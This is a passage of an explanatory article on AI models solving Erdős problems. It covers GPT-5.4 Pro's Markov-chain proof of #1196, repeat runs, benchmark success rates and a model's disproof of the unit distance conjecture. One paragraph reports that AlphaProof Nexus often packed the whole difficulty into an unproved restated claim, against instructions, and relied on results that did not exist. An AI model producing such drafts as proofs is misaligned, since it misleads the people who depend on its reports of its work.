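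For the primitive set {4, 6}, the chain hits 4 with probability 0.44 and 6 with probability 0.28, for a total of 0.72. The remaining 0.28 is the probability of the path 12 → 3 → 1, which jumps from a number with three prime factors to a number with one, skipping those with exactly two. These jumps don't cause problems in the proof of #1196, but they did in some of the later applications.

Alexeev and colleagues also describe the older method as a chain, which they call the Mertens chain. It always divides by the largest prime factor, so from 12 it always goes to 4, 2 and 1. Tao explains that repeatedly removing the largest prime tends to leave numbers whose largest prime is unusually small. The weight that suits this chain is therefore about 1/(*n* log *P*(*n*)), not 1/(*n* log *n*), and the difference accounts for the factor of 1.781. The von Mangoldt chain is more likely to remove a large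 prime than a small one, since log *p* is larger, but it can remove either, which is enough to eliminate the bias.

### The proof as a flow

Alexeev and colleagues give several versions of the proof. One of the shortest treats the numbers as junctions in a network of pipes. Whenever *q* is a prime power, a pipe leads from *nq* down to *n* and carries a flow of

Λ(*q*) / (*nq* · log²(*nq*)).

This is the weight of *nq* in the Erdős sum multiplied by the probability that the von Mangoldt chain moves from *nq* to *n*.

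The pipe from *n* to *n*/*q* carries Λ(*q*)/(*n* log² *n*). The values of Λ(*q*) add up to log *n*, so the total flow out of *n* is 1/(*n* log *n*), which is the weight of *n*.

The flow into *n* comes from all the multiples *nq*, so it is an infinite sum. Another theorem of Mertens says that the sum of Λ(*q*)/*q* for *q* up to *t* stays within a fixed distance of log *t*. This means that one can replace the sum by an integral with only a small error, and the inflow is about

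(1/*n*) ∫₁^∞ d*t* / (*t* log²(*nt*)) = 1/(*n* log *n*).

Inflow and outflow therefore nearly balance. The difference at *n* is at most a constant times 1/(*n* log² *n*), and the differences for all numbers from *x* upwards add up to at most a constant times 1/log *x*, written *O*(1/log *x*).

Let *A* be a primitive set whose members are all at least *x*. It is enough to consider finite sets, because the Erdős sum of an infinite set is the limit of the sums of its finite parts. Mark off a region of the network containing the members of *A* and all their divisors that are at least *x*.

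Every pipe into a member *a* of *A* comes from outside the region. If the region contained a larger multiple *aq*, then *aq* would divide some member of *A*, and so *a* would divide that member too, which is impossible because *A* is primitive. Together, the members of *A* therefore bring at least *f*(*A*) into the region, up to an error of *O*(1/log *x*). A commenter on Bloom's page observed that the proof doesn't need *A* to be primitive anywhere else.

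Every pipe that leaves the region leads to a number below *x*, because it leads to a divisor of some member of *A* and the region contains all such divisors that are at least *x*. The outflow is therefore at most the network's total flow from numbers that are at least *x* to numbers below *x*.

That total doesn't depend on *A*. For a fixed number *m* below *x*, the flow arriving from numbers at or above *x* is about

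(1/*m*) ∫ d*t* / (*t* log²(*mt*)), with *t* running from *x*/*m* to infinity,

which equals 1/(*m* log *x*). The sum of 1/*m* over all *m* below *x* is about log *x*, so the total is log *x*/log *x* = 1, again with an error of *O*(1/log *x*).

Apart from the small imbalances, whatever flows into the region must flow out again. Hence

*f*(*A*) ≤ 1 + *O*(1/log *x*),

which proves the conjecture. It is also slightly stronger than what Erdős and his colleagues had asked for, because it shows how quickly the excess over 1 must shrink. Nat Sothanaphan, with help from GPT, later found that one can take the main part of the error to be γ/log *x*. For sets of numbers above a million, that term is about 0.04.

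Another version has no error term at all, if one changes the weights slightly. Instead of going down from a large number, the chain starts at 1 and goes up by random multiplications, with probabilities chosen so that it reverses the von Mangoldt chain. It hits each *n* above 1 with probability exactly

ν(*n*) = ∫₁^∞ log *n* / (ζ(*s*) *nˢ*) d*s*,

where ζ(*s*), the Riemann zeta function, is the sum of 1/*nˢ* over all whole numbers *n*. The values of ν(*n*) over any primitive set therefore add up to at most 1. For large *n*, the ratio of ν(*n*) to 1/(*n* log *n*) approaches 1, so #1196 follows again. Tao had conjectured that a weight with this exact balance existed, and George Lowther proved it. Will Sawin and Barreto then found the formula independently of each other.

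### What else the method proved

The conjecture about infinite chains, #1217, also dates from 1966 and has the same three authors. It concerns sets that are too large to be primitive. Suppose the Erdős sum of the members of *A* up to *x* is about Δ · log log *x* for arbitrarily large *x*, where Δ is a positive constant. (For the set of all whole numbers above 1, Δ is 1.) The conjecture is that *A* must then contain an infinite sequence, each member dividing the next, that has about Δ · log log *x* members up to *x* for infinitely many *x*. In 1966, Erdős, Sárközy and Szemerédi could prove this only with Δ/1.781 in place of Δ, so their result was again too weak by a factor of *e*^γ.

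The upward chain removes it. Since the chain hits *n* with probability close to 1/(*n* log *n*), it meets on average about Δ · log log *x* members of *A* up to *x*. At least one possible chain must meet at least the average number. This gives a suitable chain for a single *x*, but different values of *x* might need different chains. Alexeev and colleagues get around this by also bounding the average of the square of the count, which shows that the average doesn't come only from a few exceptional chains. So, with positive probability, a single chain meets enough members of *A* up to *x* for infinitely many values of *x*.

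The method also gives a much shorter proof of #164, the theorem that the primes have the largest Erdős sum. Lichtman's 2022 proof needed explicit estimates for small numbers and a computation with the first hundred million odd primes. In the new proof, the downward chain stops when it reaches a prime. The original von Mangoldt chain could jump from a prime power such as 8 to 1, so the modified chain adds the probability of that jump to the probability of moving to the prime 2.

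This time it isn't enough for inflow and outflow to balance approximately for large numbers. The inflow must never exceed the outflow, even at 2 or 3. The necessary estimate comes from an inequality for the zeta function,

Σ Λ(*q*)/*q*^(1+*u*) ≤ log 2 / (2*ᵘ* − 1) for every *u* > 0,

where the sum runs over all *q*. From this, Alexeev and colleagues show that if *n* = 2*ʸ*, the inflow at *n* in the original chain is at most *y*/(*y* + ½) times the outflow. At *n* = 2, where *y* is 1, this leaves room for an extra third of the outflow. Redirecting the jumps adds only about 0.164 of it, so there is space to spare.

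One can then run the process upwards, starting with an amount 1/(*p* log *p*) at each prime *p*. The amount that passes through any number *n* is exactly 1/(*n* log *n*). A primitive set can meet each upward chain at most once, so its Erdős sum is at most the total starting amount, which is the sum for the primes, 1.6366.

Lichtman had shown that for any odd prime *p*, a primitive set whose members all have smallest prime factor *p* has an Erdős sum no larger than that of {*p*} alone, but in 2022 he left the case *p* = 2 open. A related argument proves that case, so no primitive set of even numbers has an Erdős sum above 1/(2 log 2), or about 0.721.

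The more general Banks–Martin conjecture concerns numbers with at least *k* prime factors in total, all from a given set of primes. The original conjecture was that no primitive set of such numbers has a larger Erdős sum than the set of those with exactly *k* factors. Earlier work had shown that this can fail when 2 is among the primes. When all primes are allowed and *k* is large, the sum for numbers with exactly *k* factors is about 1 − 0.0656*k*²/2*ᵏ*. This increases towards 1, so the numbers with *k* + 1 factors have a larger sum than those with *k*.

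Alexeev and colleagues also prove Lichtman's revised conjecture, which allows only odd primes. Here the chain's jumps are a problem, because it could skip all the numbers with exactly *k* factors. They instead use a chain that removes one prime at a time, with log *p* multiplied by *p*/(*p* − 2). The formula is undefined for *p* = 2, which fits the restriction to odd primes. Specialists had long seen the Banks–Martin conjecture as a "master theorem" for the area, and the revised form also implies #1196, though without the explicit error term.

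Other people found some of the consequences. Przemek Chojecki used similar methods and GPT-5.4 to answer Erdős Problem #858, about sets in which only certain kinds of multiples are forbidden. According to a comment recorded by Bloom in *Erdős Problem #858*, this took a messy exchange with several instances of GPT-5.4 Pro because a single prompt was not enough. Sawin found analogues for polynomials, and Ofir Gorodetsky found them for permutations.

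The formula for ν(*n*) also led to what Alexeev and colleagues call the zeta process. For each *s* above 1, there is a random whole number that equals *n* with probability 1/(ζ(*s*)*nˢ*). The process links these random numbers so that, as *s* decreases towards 1, the number changes only by being multiplied. ν(*n*) is the probability that *n* ever appears. By November 2026, *Exact Sampling of Almost Surely Finite Sequences of Independent Events* (2026), a paper outside this group of problems, had cited the process as a recent use of a classical way to build random numbers from their prime factors.

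Besides proving new results, Alexeev and colleagues used the method to recover a known inequality about primitive sets in an interval, but they could not recover the best constant in a classical special case. They also could not make progress on #143, a version of Erdős's 1935 theorem for sets of real numbers, where there seems to be no suitable system of divisors for a chain to follow.

### The model's part and the people's part

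The paper's AI disclosure shows that the division of labour varied from one result to another:

| Result | Origin of the initial proof |
|---|---|
| #1196 | Autonomous run of GPT-5.4 Pro |
| #1217 | A similar autonomous run |
| Short proof of #164 | People supplied the downward chain and suggested two key inequalities; GPT-5.4 Pro assisted |
| Revised Banks–Martin conjecture | An early version of GPT-5.5 Pro assisted |
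| Primitive sets of even numbers | GPT-5.4 Pro helped |

The eight human authors wrote the published proofs, using the models' proofs as starting points where helpful, and checked everything. They also asked ChatGPT to search the literature, proofread the paper and suggest further remarks. Five remarks in the paper grew out of those suggestions, and the authors discarded several other suggestions. OpenAI's programming tool Codex wrote the Lean proof of #164.

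For #1196, the crucial choice was to use von Mangoldt weights, which were already prominent in the model's original output. The general framework came later. In the post accompanying the paper by Alexeev and colleagues, Tao writes that the AI-assisted proofs uncovered the switch to the new chain, but not quite in the paper's notation and framework. It was people who recognised the older arguments as a special case of the same method and found the exact weight ν(*n*), partly in public discussion on Bloom's website. The paper and Tao's post appeared in early May, three weeks after Price's prompt.

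This account comes from people with a stake in the result. Alexeev works at OpenAI. The Decoder reported that Barreto, who called the Markov chain technique a creative step that mathematicians had overlooked, said at the time that he would soon join the company. But the chat for #1196 is public, so readers can check what Price told the model rather than rely on the disclosure alone.

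## What the model's reasoning and ten repeat runs show

Alexeev and colleagues credit GPT-5.4 Pro with the first proof of #1196 but don't explain how the model arrived at the von Mangoldt weights. Price's shared chat includes a summary of the chain of thought. Mathematicians on Bloom's forum searched the summary for the moment when the idea appeared but didn't find it.

### The published chain of thought

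A commenter on Bloom's page gives the most detailed description of the summary. The idea of controlling the primitive set with a random chain of divisors, as in Lubell's argument, appears early on, and the final proof works in essentially this way. About halfway through, the model switched to quite different directions, including a search for counterexamples. It then returned to the idea, but with weights closer to those in the earlier literature than to the ones that solve the problem. The von Mangoldt function is prominent in the model's answer but doesn't appear in the summary.

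The commenter called the process "quite chaotic", but added that many mathematicians' first thoughts about a problem would look similar. But one can ask a mathematician what happened. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture at the 2026 International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) writes that authors help others absorb a proof by describing their insights and false starts. He calls current AI tools "quite opaque about their own problem-solving process", especially when their inner workings are a corporate secret. One forum participant thought OpenAI withheld the full text mainly for commercial reasons, since a competitor could use it to train another model.

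Another comment on the page raised two questions: where the von Mangoldt idea came from, and why the model kept it after dropping so many others. The second matters just as much, because someone with one good idea among a hundred still has to recognise it. The summary contains almost no trace of this filtering, but the model somehow turned the right idea into a proof.

One participant suggested an answer to the first question after trying to reverse-engineer the proof with a related model, GPT-5.4 Thinking. Suppose that a chain moves from *n* to *n*/*q* with probability *w*(*q*)/*C*(*n*), where *C*(*n*) is the sum of *w*(*q*) over all divisors *q* of *n*. For the chain to match the weights 1/(*n* log *n*), the quantity

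log *m* · Σ *w*(*q*) / (*q* · log(*mq*) · *C*(*mq*))

must be close to 1 for large *m*, where the sum runs over all *q*. The model strongly favoured setting *C*(*n*) = log *n*, because otherwise the sum had no reason to simplify. After that there is no choice left, since Λ is the only function whose values over the divisors of *n* always add up to log *n*. On this account, the strategy came from asking what would make the calculation easiest. The participant admitted that the reasons were "rather ad hoc", and GPT-5.4 Thinking was working backwards from a known proof.

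### The model's later account of its own reasoning

A computer scientist on the forum continued Price's conversation with GPT-5.4 Pro and asked it to trace where each part of its solution had come from. GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote the prompts. The participant who had raised the two questions found the result "somewhat helpful, but still inconclusive" at the most critical points.

The computer scientist then questioned the model again, this time about those two points. It still could not identify when the von Mangoldt idea appeared. The conclusion was that the model had kept the idea "not because it had fewer defects, but because its defects were more repairable". Each apparent gap had led to a specific check, which then succeeded. A rival approach based on the smallest prime factor kept running into the same error, even after several adjustments.

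Many mathematicians would recognise this as a sensible way to choose between ideas, but the account is weak evidence of what happened during the 80 minutes. GPT-5.4 Pro gave it when the finished proof was already in the conversation, and GPT-5.4 Thinking wrote both the questions and the summary of the answers. Nobody outside OpenAI can compare the account with the full chain of thought. A model asked to justify a choice is likely to produce a reasonable justification whether or not it is the true one.

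### Luck and the ten repeat runs

Before anyone had repeated the experiment, some participants suspected that the model was, as one of them wrote, in some sense "lucky" to have found the approach that worked. They had looked at similar chains, including a natural alternative that removes one prime factor at a time, so that 12 can go to 6 or 4 but never directly to 3. The neat formula they found for this chain's weights gives too little weight to numbers with repeated prime factors (by a factor of 6 for a number divisible by 2³, for example), so those weights can't settle #1196 directly.

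A second participant replied that the success of the von Mangoldt chain was "not exactly luck". The probability of moving from *nq* to *n* is Λ(*q*)/log(*nq*), which depends on the size of *n* but not on its prime factors, so the weight of *n* can consistently depend only on its size too. The first participant later agreed that the alternative chain probably also has suitable weights, but without a neat formula. The second participant still suspected that the model had been somewhat lucky to find the right chain, given how models usually performed on similar problems.

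The comment with the two questions also raised the problem of "survivor bias", since people were running thousands of instances of these models on Erdős problems and reporting almost only the successes. Perhaps the summary contained no coherent strategy because the model had none, and the proof was one attempt among a great many that happened to work. The commenter proposed running the model on #1196 again without internet access, announcing the experiment in advance and promising to report the results either way.

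The consultancy Arb Research sent Tao ten more runs of GPT-5.4 Pro on #1196, in which the model was asked not to search the internet. After a quick reading, Tao reported on Bloom's page that the model claimed a proof in eight runs and only judged the conjecture plausible in the other two. The eight runs took between 38 and 67 minutes, with an average of about 55, so all were faster than Price's run. One of the failed runs lasted 65 minutes, and the other stopped after two minutes, possibly because of a technical fault.

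If each run had a one-in-ten chance of success, eight or more successes would be expected in fewer than one in two million sets of ten runs. Ten runs are too few to pin down the true rate, which could plausibly be anywhere from about 45 to 97 per cent. A claimed proof may also be wrong, though Alexeev and colleagues call several of the Arb outputs proofs.

Almost all the runs used a random chain with suitable probabilities of hitting each number, and many used the name "Lubell method" for this. None highlighted the von Mangoldt chain or described the argument as a flow. Several reached the exact inequality for the weight ν(*n*), which has no error term, so the model was also able to find the refinement of the proof that people on the forum had derived.

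Two of the runs built the chain from random "clocks". Alexeev and colleagues trace the zeta process to the Arb proofs. Their version of it shows how close these routes are to the original one. Each prime *p* has an infinite list of independent random numbers, each of which is at least *s* with probability 1/*pˢ*. The exponent of *p* is the count of numbers in its list before the first one smaller than *s*. As *s* increases, the exponents never rise, so each new integer divides the one before.

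Suppose the process is at 12 = 2² × 3. The next step depends on which of three random numbers *s* passes first. If it is the second number on the list for 2, the exponent of 2 falls to 1 and the process moves to 6. If it is the first number on that list, the exponent falls to 0 and the process moves to 3. If it is the first number on the list for 3, the process moves to 4. These moves have probabilities log 2/log 12, log 2/log 12 and log 3/log 12, the same as in the von Mangoldt chain. Some of the Arb proofs used a slightly different version of the clocks, but it behaves nearly the same way for large numbers. So the runs had found the same strategy in another form, without giving prominence to the function that had seemed mysterious in the first proof.

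This makes it very unlikely that Price just got a lucky run. One participant thought that so many workable variations were a good sign for a "discovery". Tao concluded that the problem has several natural approaches, which make it "quite tractable". That makes the result less impressive than a unique insight would be, but it is better evidence that the model can find such a strategy reliably.

The runs leave other explanations open. The original proof was already public when Arb Research did the runs, and it asked the model not to search the internet. If the runs had copied that proof, though, one would expect the von Mangoldt chain to feature prominently in them. It is harder to rule out that the model drew on its training data. One participant's literature review, made with Gemini, connected the clocks to existing work on random prime factorisations, particularly by Richard Arratia. The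 individual random numbers in the zeta process were well known, but linking them into one chain of divisors seemed to be new.

The repeat runs also have a selection bias that more runs can't remove, since people tested #1196 again because the model had already solved it. An 80 per cent success rate on that problem doesn't show how many other problems the model would have failed on, no matter how many times it was run.

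### What the specialists had missed

Besides the "wrong turn at move one", Tao had spoken to Scientific American of "some kind of mental block". After reading the Arb runs, he wrote more specifically that the literature had begun by moving the problem to a continuous setting, whereas the AI runs stayed with whole numbers and used tools from discrete mathematics.

Another participant objected that no such move had taken place. Erdős's 1935 argument, with its separate collections of multiples, is entirely discrete, and Lichtman's builds on it. A 2024 paper by Ofir Gorodetsky, Lichtman and a colleague does use an integral, but to calculate the Erdős sum of the numbers with exactly *k* prime factors, where it gives a more accurate answer than the new method. The objector thought the old approach was if anything "too discrete", because it assigned each number wholly to one collection instead of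 spreading the number's weight over several possibilities.

Tao accepted that "continuous" and "discrete" were the wrong words. He had meant to distinguish the size of a number from its prime factorisation. The earlier arguments relied mainly on size, while the new ones make full use of the factorisation. Lichtman replied that he had been thinking the same thing in different language, and that his own plan to add one prime factor at a time might have led to the same place in the limit.

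This makes the "wrong turn" look less like a blunder, because Lichtman had already identified what the old method left out.

Specialists were already using probability in all but name before the AI model worked on the problem. The shares of the whole numbers in Erdős's argument are probabilities, and the older work can be read as using the Mertens chain, though that chain is deterministic on the way down. The model also drew on analytic number theory, which is where the von Mangoldt function comes from. Some retellings nonetheless claim that experts ignored probability until an AI thought of it. Ludditus' *vibe solving the erdos 1196 problem* (2026), for example, contrasts the specialists' analytic number theory with a model that looked at the problem "through the lens of probability theory".

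Castelvecchi's feature gives the opposite account, in which experts rephrased the problem in terms of probability and the model didn't. That is fairer to the experts, but the chain of thought shows the model considering random chains from early on. The new step was to choose randomly among all the prime factors, with probabilities that produce the right weights.

### Counting the failures

Even a full chain of thought for #1196 would not show how often such attempts fail. In a social media post, Tao described the "strong reporting bias against disclosing negative results" as one of the biggest obstacles to judging AI tools. People whose models make no progress have little reason to announce it, and few others share such announcements. In April, Tao told Quanta Magazine that the models were achieving "scattered successes among a big sea of unreported failures".

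A success rate is only meaningful if someone fixes the list of problems beforehand and reports every outcome. *Advancing Mathematics Research with AI-Driven Formal Proof Search* (Tsoukalas, Kovsharov and colleagues, 2026) does this for AlphaProof Nexus, a Google DeepMind system that writes proofs in Lean. The system starts from a Lean file that states a problem and has the placeholder `sorry` instead of a proof. Gemini drafts a proof, usually by breaking the problem into smaller claims, and revises it in response to Lean's error messages. An older system, AlphaProof, tries to prove the smaller claims. Since Lean can only check whether a proof is complete, a cheaper Gemini model ranks the incomplete drafts, and the system mostly develops those that rank high.

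The team ran it on all 353 statements of Erdős problems then available in a public Lean collection. It proved or disproved nine, at a cost of a few hundred dollars each. It also proved 44 of 492 conjectures from the On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS), which lists sequences of whole numbers and their known or suspected properties.

Adamczewski and Bloom point out in *FrontierMath Erdős* that the nine statements belong to seven problems, of which only four are unambiguously settled. A fifth depends on how one interprets the word "density", and for the other two the system settled only some parts or a variant. Similarly, *From Solvers to Research* (2026) warns against reading Aletheia's 13 out of 700 as a success rate for proofs, partly because not all 700 problems were really open.

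Most of the nine AlphaProof Nexus proofs combine known techniques. Problem #125, for example, concerns sums of two numbers, one written with only the digits 0 and 1 in base 3 and the other with only 0 and 1 in base 4. The question is whether these sums make up at least some fixed positive share of the whole numbers up to every large limit. The system proved that they don't, using places where a power of 3 is close to a power of 4, so that the gaps in the two sets of numbers line up.

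A result from optimisation is closer to what happened with #1196. Previous work had analysed a certain step-by-step method as a continuous motion. AlphaProof Nexus worked directly with the separate steps, found a new choice of step sizes and proved a better bound. The idea of varying the step sizes came from its users, who had marked them as something it could change.

Tsoukalas and colleagues also examined a sample of the failures. The system often put the whole difficulty into one unproved claim that restated the original problem in slightly different words, even when the prompt told it not to. In other cases it relied on supposedly established results that did not exist. Without Lean to check them, some of these drafts might have been mistaken for proofs.

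Success rates also depend heavily on the model, the budget and the choice of problems:

| System | Problems | Attempted | Resolved | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaProof Nexus | Erdős statements available in Lean | 353 | 9 | 2.5% |
| AlphaProof Nexus | OEIS conjectures | 492 | 44 | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | The same OEIS conjectures | 492 | 147 | 30% |
| Claude Fable 5 | A random sample of them | 100 | 44 | 44% |
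| GPT-6 Astra | Erdős problems chosen by Bloom | 68 | 2 | 3% |

The third and fourth rows come from Adamczewski (2026), in *OEIS Open*. Claude Opus 4.8 had only a few simple tools and at most $50 per conjecture, yet it resolved more than three times as many conjectures as AlphaProof Nexus had a few months earlier. Claude Fable 5 had up to $200. Across the models, a tenfold increase in spending raised the success rate by roughly ten percentage points. Access to 476,000 mathematics papers made no difference.

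Most of the OEIS conjectures had probably received little attention. One mathematician, Zhi-Wei Sun, had proposed 37 per cent of them, and for nearly half, the encyclopedia's entry on the sequence listed no references. Bloom, by contrast, chose his 68 problems for their difficulty and interest after AI systems had solved many easier ones. GPT-6 Astra resolved two of the 68 within a budget of $300 each, and four other models resolved none.

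Adamczewski and Bloom then gave GPT-6 Astra further attempts, with varying budgets. It resolved #74 in all six attempts and #126 in all four. As with #1196, the solutions took more than one route, and on a first look each set contained three distinct arguments. The model resolved three more problems in some attempts but not others. It made two to five complete attempts at each of 56 of the remaining 63 problems, and all 172 failed.

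## The May 2026 counterexample to the unit distance conjecture

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that a new general-purpose model had disproved the unit distance conjecture in geometry. This result also came from testing a model on a collection of Erdős problems, without aiming it at any one of them (OpenAI 2026). The announcement doesn't say how many problems the collection contained or how many the model failed to solve.

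The problem is #90 on Bloom's website. Erdős posed it in 1946, returned to it many times, and by 1995 was offering $500 for a proof or a disproof. Nine mathematicians wrote *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026) to accompany the announcement. In it, Bloom recalls putting the problem on a "Top 10" list in April, because earlier AI solutions had led some people to think all Erdős problems were trivial. He expected AI to make progress on a few of the ten eventually, but not as soon as a month later.

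### The question and Erdős's grid

The unit distance problem is to find the largest number of pairs among *n* points in the plane that can be exactly one unit apart. A row of points spaced one unit apart gives *n* − 1 pairs. A square grid with the same spacing gives about 2*n*, because most points have four neighbours and each pair contains two points.

Erdős got more unit-distance pairs from the same grid by choosing a longer distance as the unit. By Pythagoras's theorem, two grid points separated by *a* steps across and *b* steps up are √(*a*² + *b*²) apart. Since 65 equals both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7², there are 16 moves of length √65, counting both orders and all choices of sign: (±1, ±8), (±8, ±1), (±4, ±7) and (±7, ±4). In a large grid, each point away from the edge therefore has 16 others at distance √65, which makes about 8*n* pairs. Shrinking the grid by a factor of √65 makes these distances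 equal to 1.

The number 65 works well because it is 5 × 13, and both primes are one more than a multiple of 4. A product of *t* different primes of this kind has 4 · 2ᵗ representations as a sum of two squares, so 5 × 13 × 17 = 1,105 has 32. Each extra prime doubles the number of neighbours. It also makes the distance longer, so the grid needs more points, and each new prime costs more than the last. With the best balance, the number of pairs is about

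*n*^(1 + *c*/log log *n*)

for a constant *c*. The extra term in the exponent goes to zero as *n* grows, though very slowly.

Two circles of radius 1 meet in at most two points, so any two points have at most two neighbours in common. Erdős used this to prove an upper bound of a constant times *n*^(3/2) pairs. In 1984 Joel Spencer, Endre Szemerédi and William Trotter reduced the exponent to 4/3, and nobody has improved it since. Erdős conjectured that the maximum is close to what his grid achieves, with at most *n*^(1+*o*(1)) pairs, where the exponent approaches 1 as *n* grows.

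Most specialists believed this, partly because nobody had beaten the grid in 80 years. Morrison, in *Erdős's unit-distance conjecture is false*, gives another reason. In 2025, Noga Alon, Matija Bucić and Lisa Sauermann had shown that for typical other ways of measuring distance, the number of unit distances is only about *n* log *n*. But a proof for ordinary distance looked very hard. Tao's *A digestion of unit distance constructions* (2026) explains that when a parabola replaces the unit circle, *n*^(4/3) pairs do occur. A better upper bound would therefore have to use a property of circles that parabolas lack.

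### More factors from the same primes

The new construction generalises Erdős's grid, and the link is easiest to see with complex numbers. One can write the point (*a*, *b*) as *a* + *bi*, where *i*² = −1. When *a* and *b* are whole numbers, this is a Gaussian integer. Some ordinary primes factor further among the Gaussian integers:

5 = (2 + *i*)(2 − *i*) and 13 = (3 + 2*i*)(3 − 2*i*).

The two factors of each prime are complex conjugates, which differ only in the sign of *i*. Multiplying one factor from each pair together gives a number at distance √65 from zero. For example, (2 + *i*)(3 + 2*i*) = 4 + 7*i*, and (2 + *i*)(3 − 2*i*) = 8 − *i*. Multiplying each of the four possible products by 1, *i*, −1 or −*i* gives the 16 moves.

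Each doubling comes from a conjugate pair of factors. A prime has only one such pair among the Gaussian integers, which is why Erdős needed more and more primes. In Tao's heuristic, primes of size about *T* give an exponent of about 1 + log 2/log *T*. Using more primes forces *T* to grow, which shrinks the gain toward zero. The gain would persist if a fixed set of primes could supply an unlimited number of pairs.

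Larger number systems make that possible. A number field is built by adding roots of equations to the fractions, and it is closed under addition, subtraction, multiplication and division. Its degree is the number of fractions needed to specify one of its members. The numbers *a* + *bi*, with *a* and *b* now fractions, form a field of degree 2. Including √3 as well gives the numbers *a* + *bi* + *c*√3 + *di*√3, a field of degree 4. In this field 13 is also (4 + √3)(4 − √3), and it breaks into four prime factors, or two conjugate pairs. In a field of degree 2*f*, a single prime can have *f* conjugate pairs, which gives 2*ᶠ* choices. A prime that breaks into as many factors as the degree allows is said to "split completely".

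The model's construction fixes a finite set of primes and lets the degree of the number field go to infinity. It has to produce points in the plane from the field, find many field elements of absolute value 1, and limit the losses as the degree grows.

### A lattice in many dimensions

The integers of a high-degree field don't form a grid in the plane. For example, 2 − √3 is about 0.27, and its powers get arbitrarily close to zero, so even a small disc can contain infinitely many integers of the field. But replacing √3 by −√3 turns 2 − √3 into 2 + √3, which is about 3.73. A field of the kind needed here has *f* essentially different versions of each number, which together give a point with *f* complex coordinates. The points that come from the field's integers form a lattice, the many-dimensional equivalent of a grid, because a nonzero integer of the field can't be tiny in every version at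 once.

One then shifts the lattice if necessary and takes a window, meaning all lattice points whose coordinates have size at most a fixed *R*. Keeping only the first coordinate of each point projects the window onto the plane. No two points land in the same place, since a nonzero number is nonzero in every version. They may land extremely close together, which the problem allows.

Two projected points are one unit apart if they differ by a field element *u* whose first coordinate has absolute value 1. If any other coordinate of *u* were large, adding *u* would move most points out of the window. To prevent this, the construction starts with a field *L* in which every version of every number is real, and then adds *i*. In the resulting field, a number with absolute value 1 in one version has absolute value 1 in all of them.

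Such numbers come from dividing a number by its conjugate. For example, (2 + *i*)/(2 − *i*) = (3 + 4*i*)/5, which lies on the unit circle because 3² + 4² = 5². The division introduces a denominator, so the lattice has to be finer than the field's integers. Because the primes are fixed, the same denominator works for every degree.

### The pigeonhole principle and the towers

In many fields, factorisation into primes is not unique. In a field that includes √−5, for example, 6 equals both 2 × 3 and (1 + √−5)(1 − √−5). Mathematicians restore uniqueness by factoring into ideals, which stand in for the missing numbers. The 2*ᶠ* choices of factors therefore give 2*ᶠ* ideals, many of which may not correspond to any number in the field.

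The pigeonhole principle solves this problem. The ideals of a field fall into a finite number of classes, and the ratio of two ideals in the same class corresponds to a number. If there are *h* classes, at least one contains 2*ᶠ*/*h* or more of the ideals. Dividing all the ideals in that class by one of them gives a list of numbers, and dividing each number by its conjugate gives different elements *u* with absolute value 1.

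This helps only if the choices outnumber the classes. The number of classes can be enormous, but its limit depends on the field's discriminant, a whole number that measures how thinly the lattice is spread. Discriminants usually grow so fast with the degree that they cancel the gain. Evgeny Golod and Igor Shafarevich showed in the 1960s that some infinite towers of fields, each containing the one before, have discriminants that grow only exponentially with the degree. In such a tower, the number of classes is at most *H*ᶠ for some constant *H*. With enough primes, or high enough powers of one prime, the number of choices grows faster than that.

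Golod and Shafarevich's method is to show that the tower's symmetry group is infinite. Generators are elements that combine to give every member of a group, and relations are rules that make certain combinations cancel out. The groups in question are infinite whenever they have *d* generators and at most *d*²/4 relations. Forcing a chosen prime to split completely throughout the tower adds one relation, so one can do this for several primes and still have an infinite tower.

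It remains to count. The window contains at most *A*ᶠ points for some constant *A*. On average each point has at least *B*ᶠ neighbours at unit distance, where *B* is another constant, larger than 1. This allows for points near the edge of the window, since a large enough *R* keeps that loss small. If *n* is the number of points, then

*B*ᶠ ≥ *n*^(log *B*/log *A*),

and log *B*/log *A* doesn't change as *f* grows. Call it δ. For infinitely many *n* there are thus sets of *n* points with about *n*^(1+δ) unit distances, which contradicts the conjecture.

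### The nine mathematicians' example

OpenAI's original proof did not give a value for δ. Alon and colleagues published a shorter version with an explicit example. They let six primes, 3, 5, 7, 11, 13 and 17, ramify, meaning that some of their prime factors in the field coincide. Only ramified primes contribute to the discriminant. This choice of primes gives a group with five generators and at most five relations. Requiring the prime 101 to split completely brings the number of relations to at most six, which is less than 5²/4 = 6.25, so the tower is infinite.

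Alon and colleagues use only the factors of 101, an idea that Will Sawin, one of the nine, had after reading the model's proof. They take high powers of these factors because *k* copies of a factor can be split between a prime and its conjugate in *k* + 1 ways, instead of just two. In the example, *k* is about 7.6 × 10¹⁷, and the number of directions *u* is at least about 2.9 million to the power *f*. A rough estimate of how many points the window holds then loses almost all of this gain, leaving an exponent of about 1 + 6.24 × 10⁻³⁸. Any fixed excess over 1 is enough to disprove the conjecture, though *n* would need about 5 × 10³⁶ digits for *n* raised to this excess to reach 2.

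The model's own argument was slightly more complicated. It used many split primes without powers and built towers from extensions of degree 3, whereas the nine mathematicians use degree 2. They found the reason for this unclear, though one line of the chain of thought mentions "nuisances" in the degree 2 case. The model produced the mathematics in a single run, and people then improved the exposition with the help of Codex. Lijie Chen of OpenAI ran the model, and Mark Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney checked the proof.

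### A new use for known tools

Most of the ingredients were already in the literature. Jordan Ellenberg and Akshay Venkatesh had used a similar pigeonhole argument, which they credited to a suggestion by two colleagues, to study the classes of ideals. Hendrik Lenstra had used infinite towers to construct error-correcting codes, and others had used them to pack spheres. Farshid Hajir, Christian Maire and Ravi Ramakrishna had built towers in which not just one prime but infinitely many split completely. (Melanie Matchett Wood, another of the nine, criticised the model's paper for not citing closely related work.)

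Alon and colleagues single out the growing degree as the novel ingredient. High-dimensional lattices are a natural choice for codes and sphere packings, which are high-dimensional problems, but the unit distance problem is set in the plane, as was Erdős's lattice. Arul Shankar, a number theorist among the nine, explains that Erdős fixed the field and used more and more primes, while the model fixed the primes and varied the field. The strategy was new to discrete geometry, but Shankar notes that number theorists often make this switch in other settings, though using a tower of ever larger fields is much less common.

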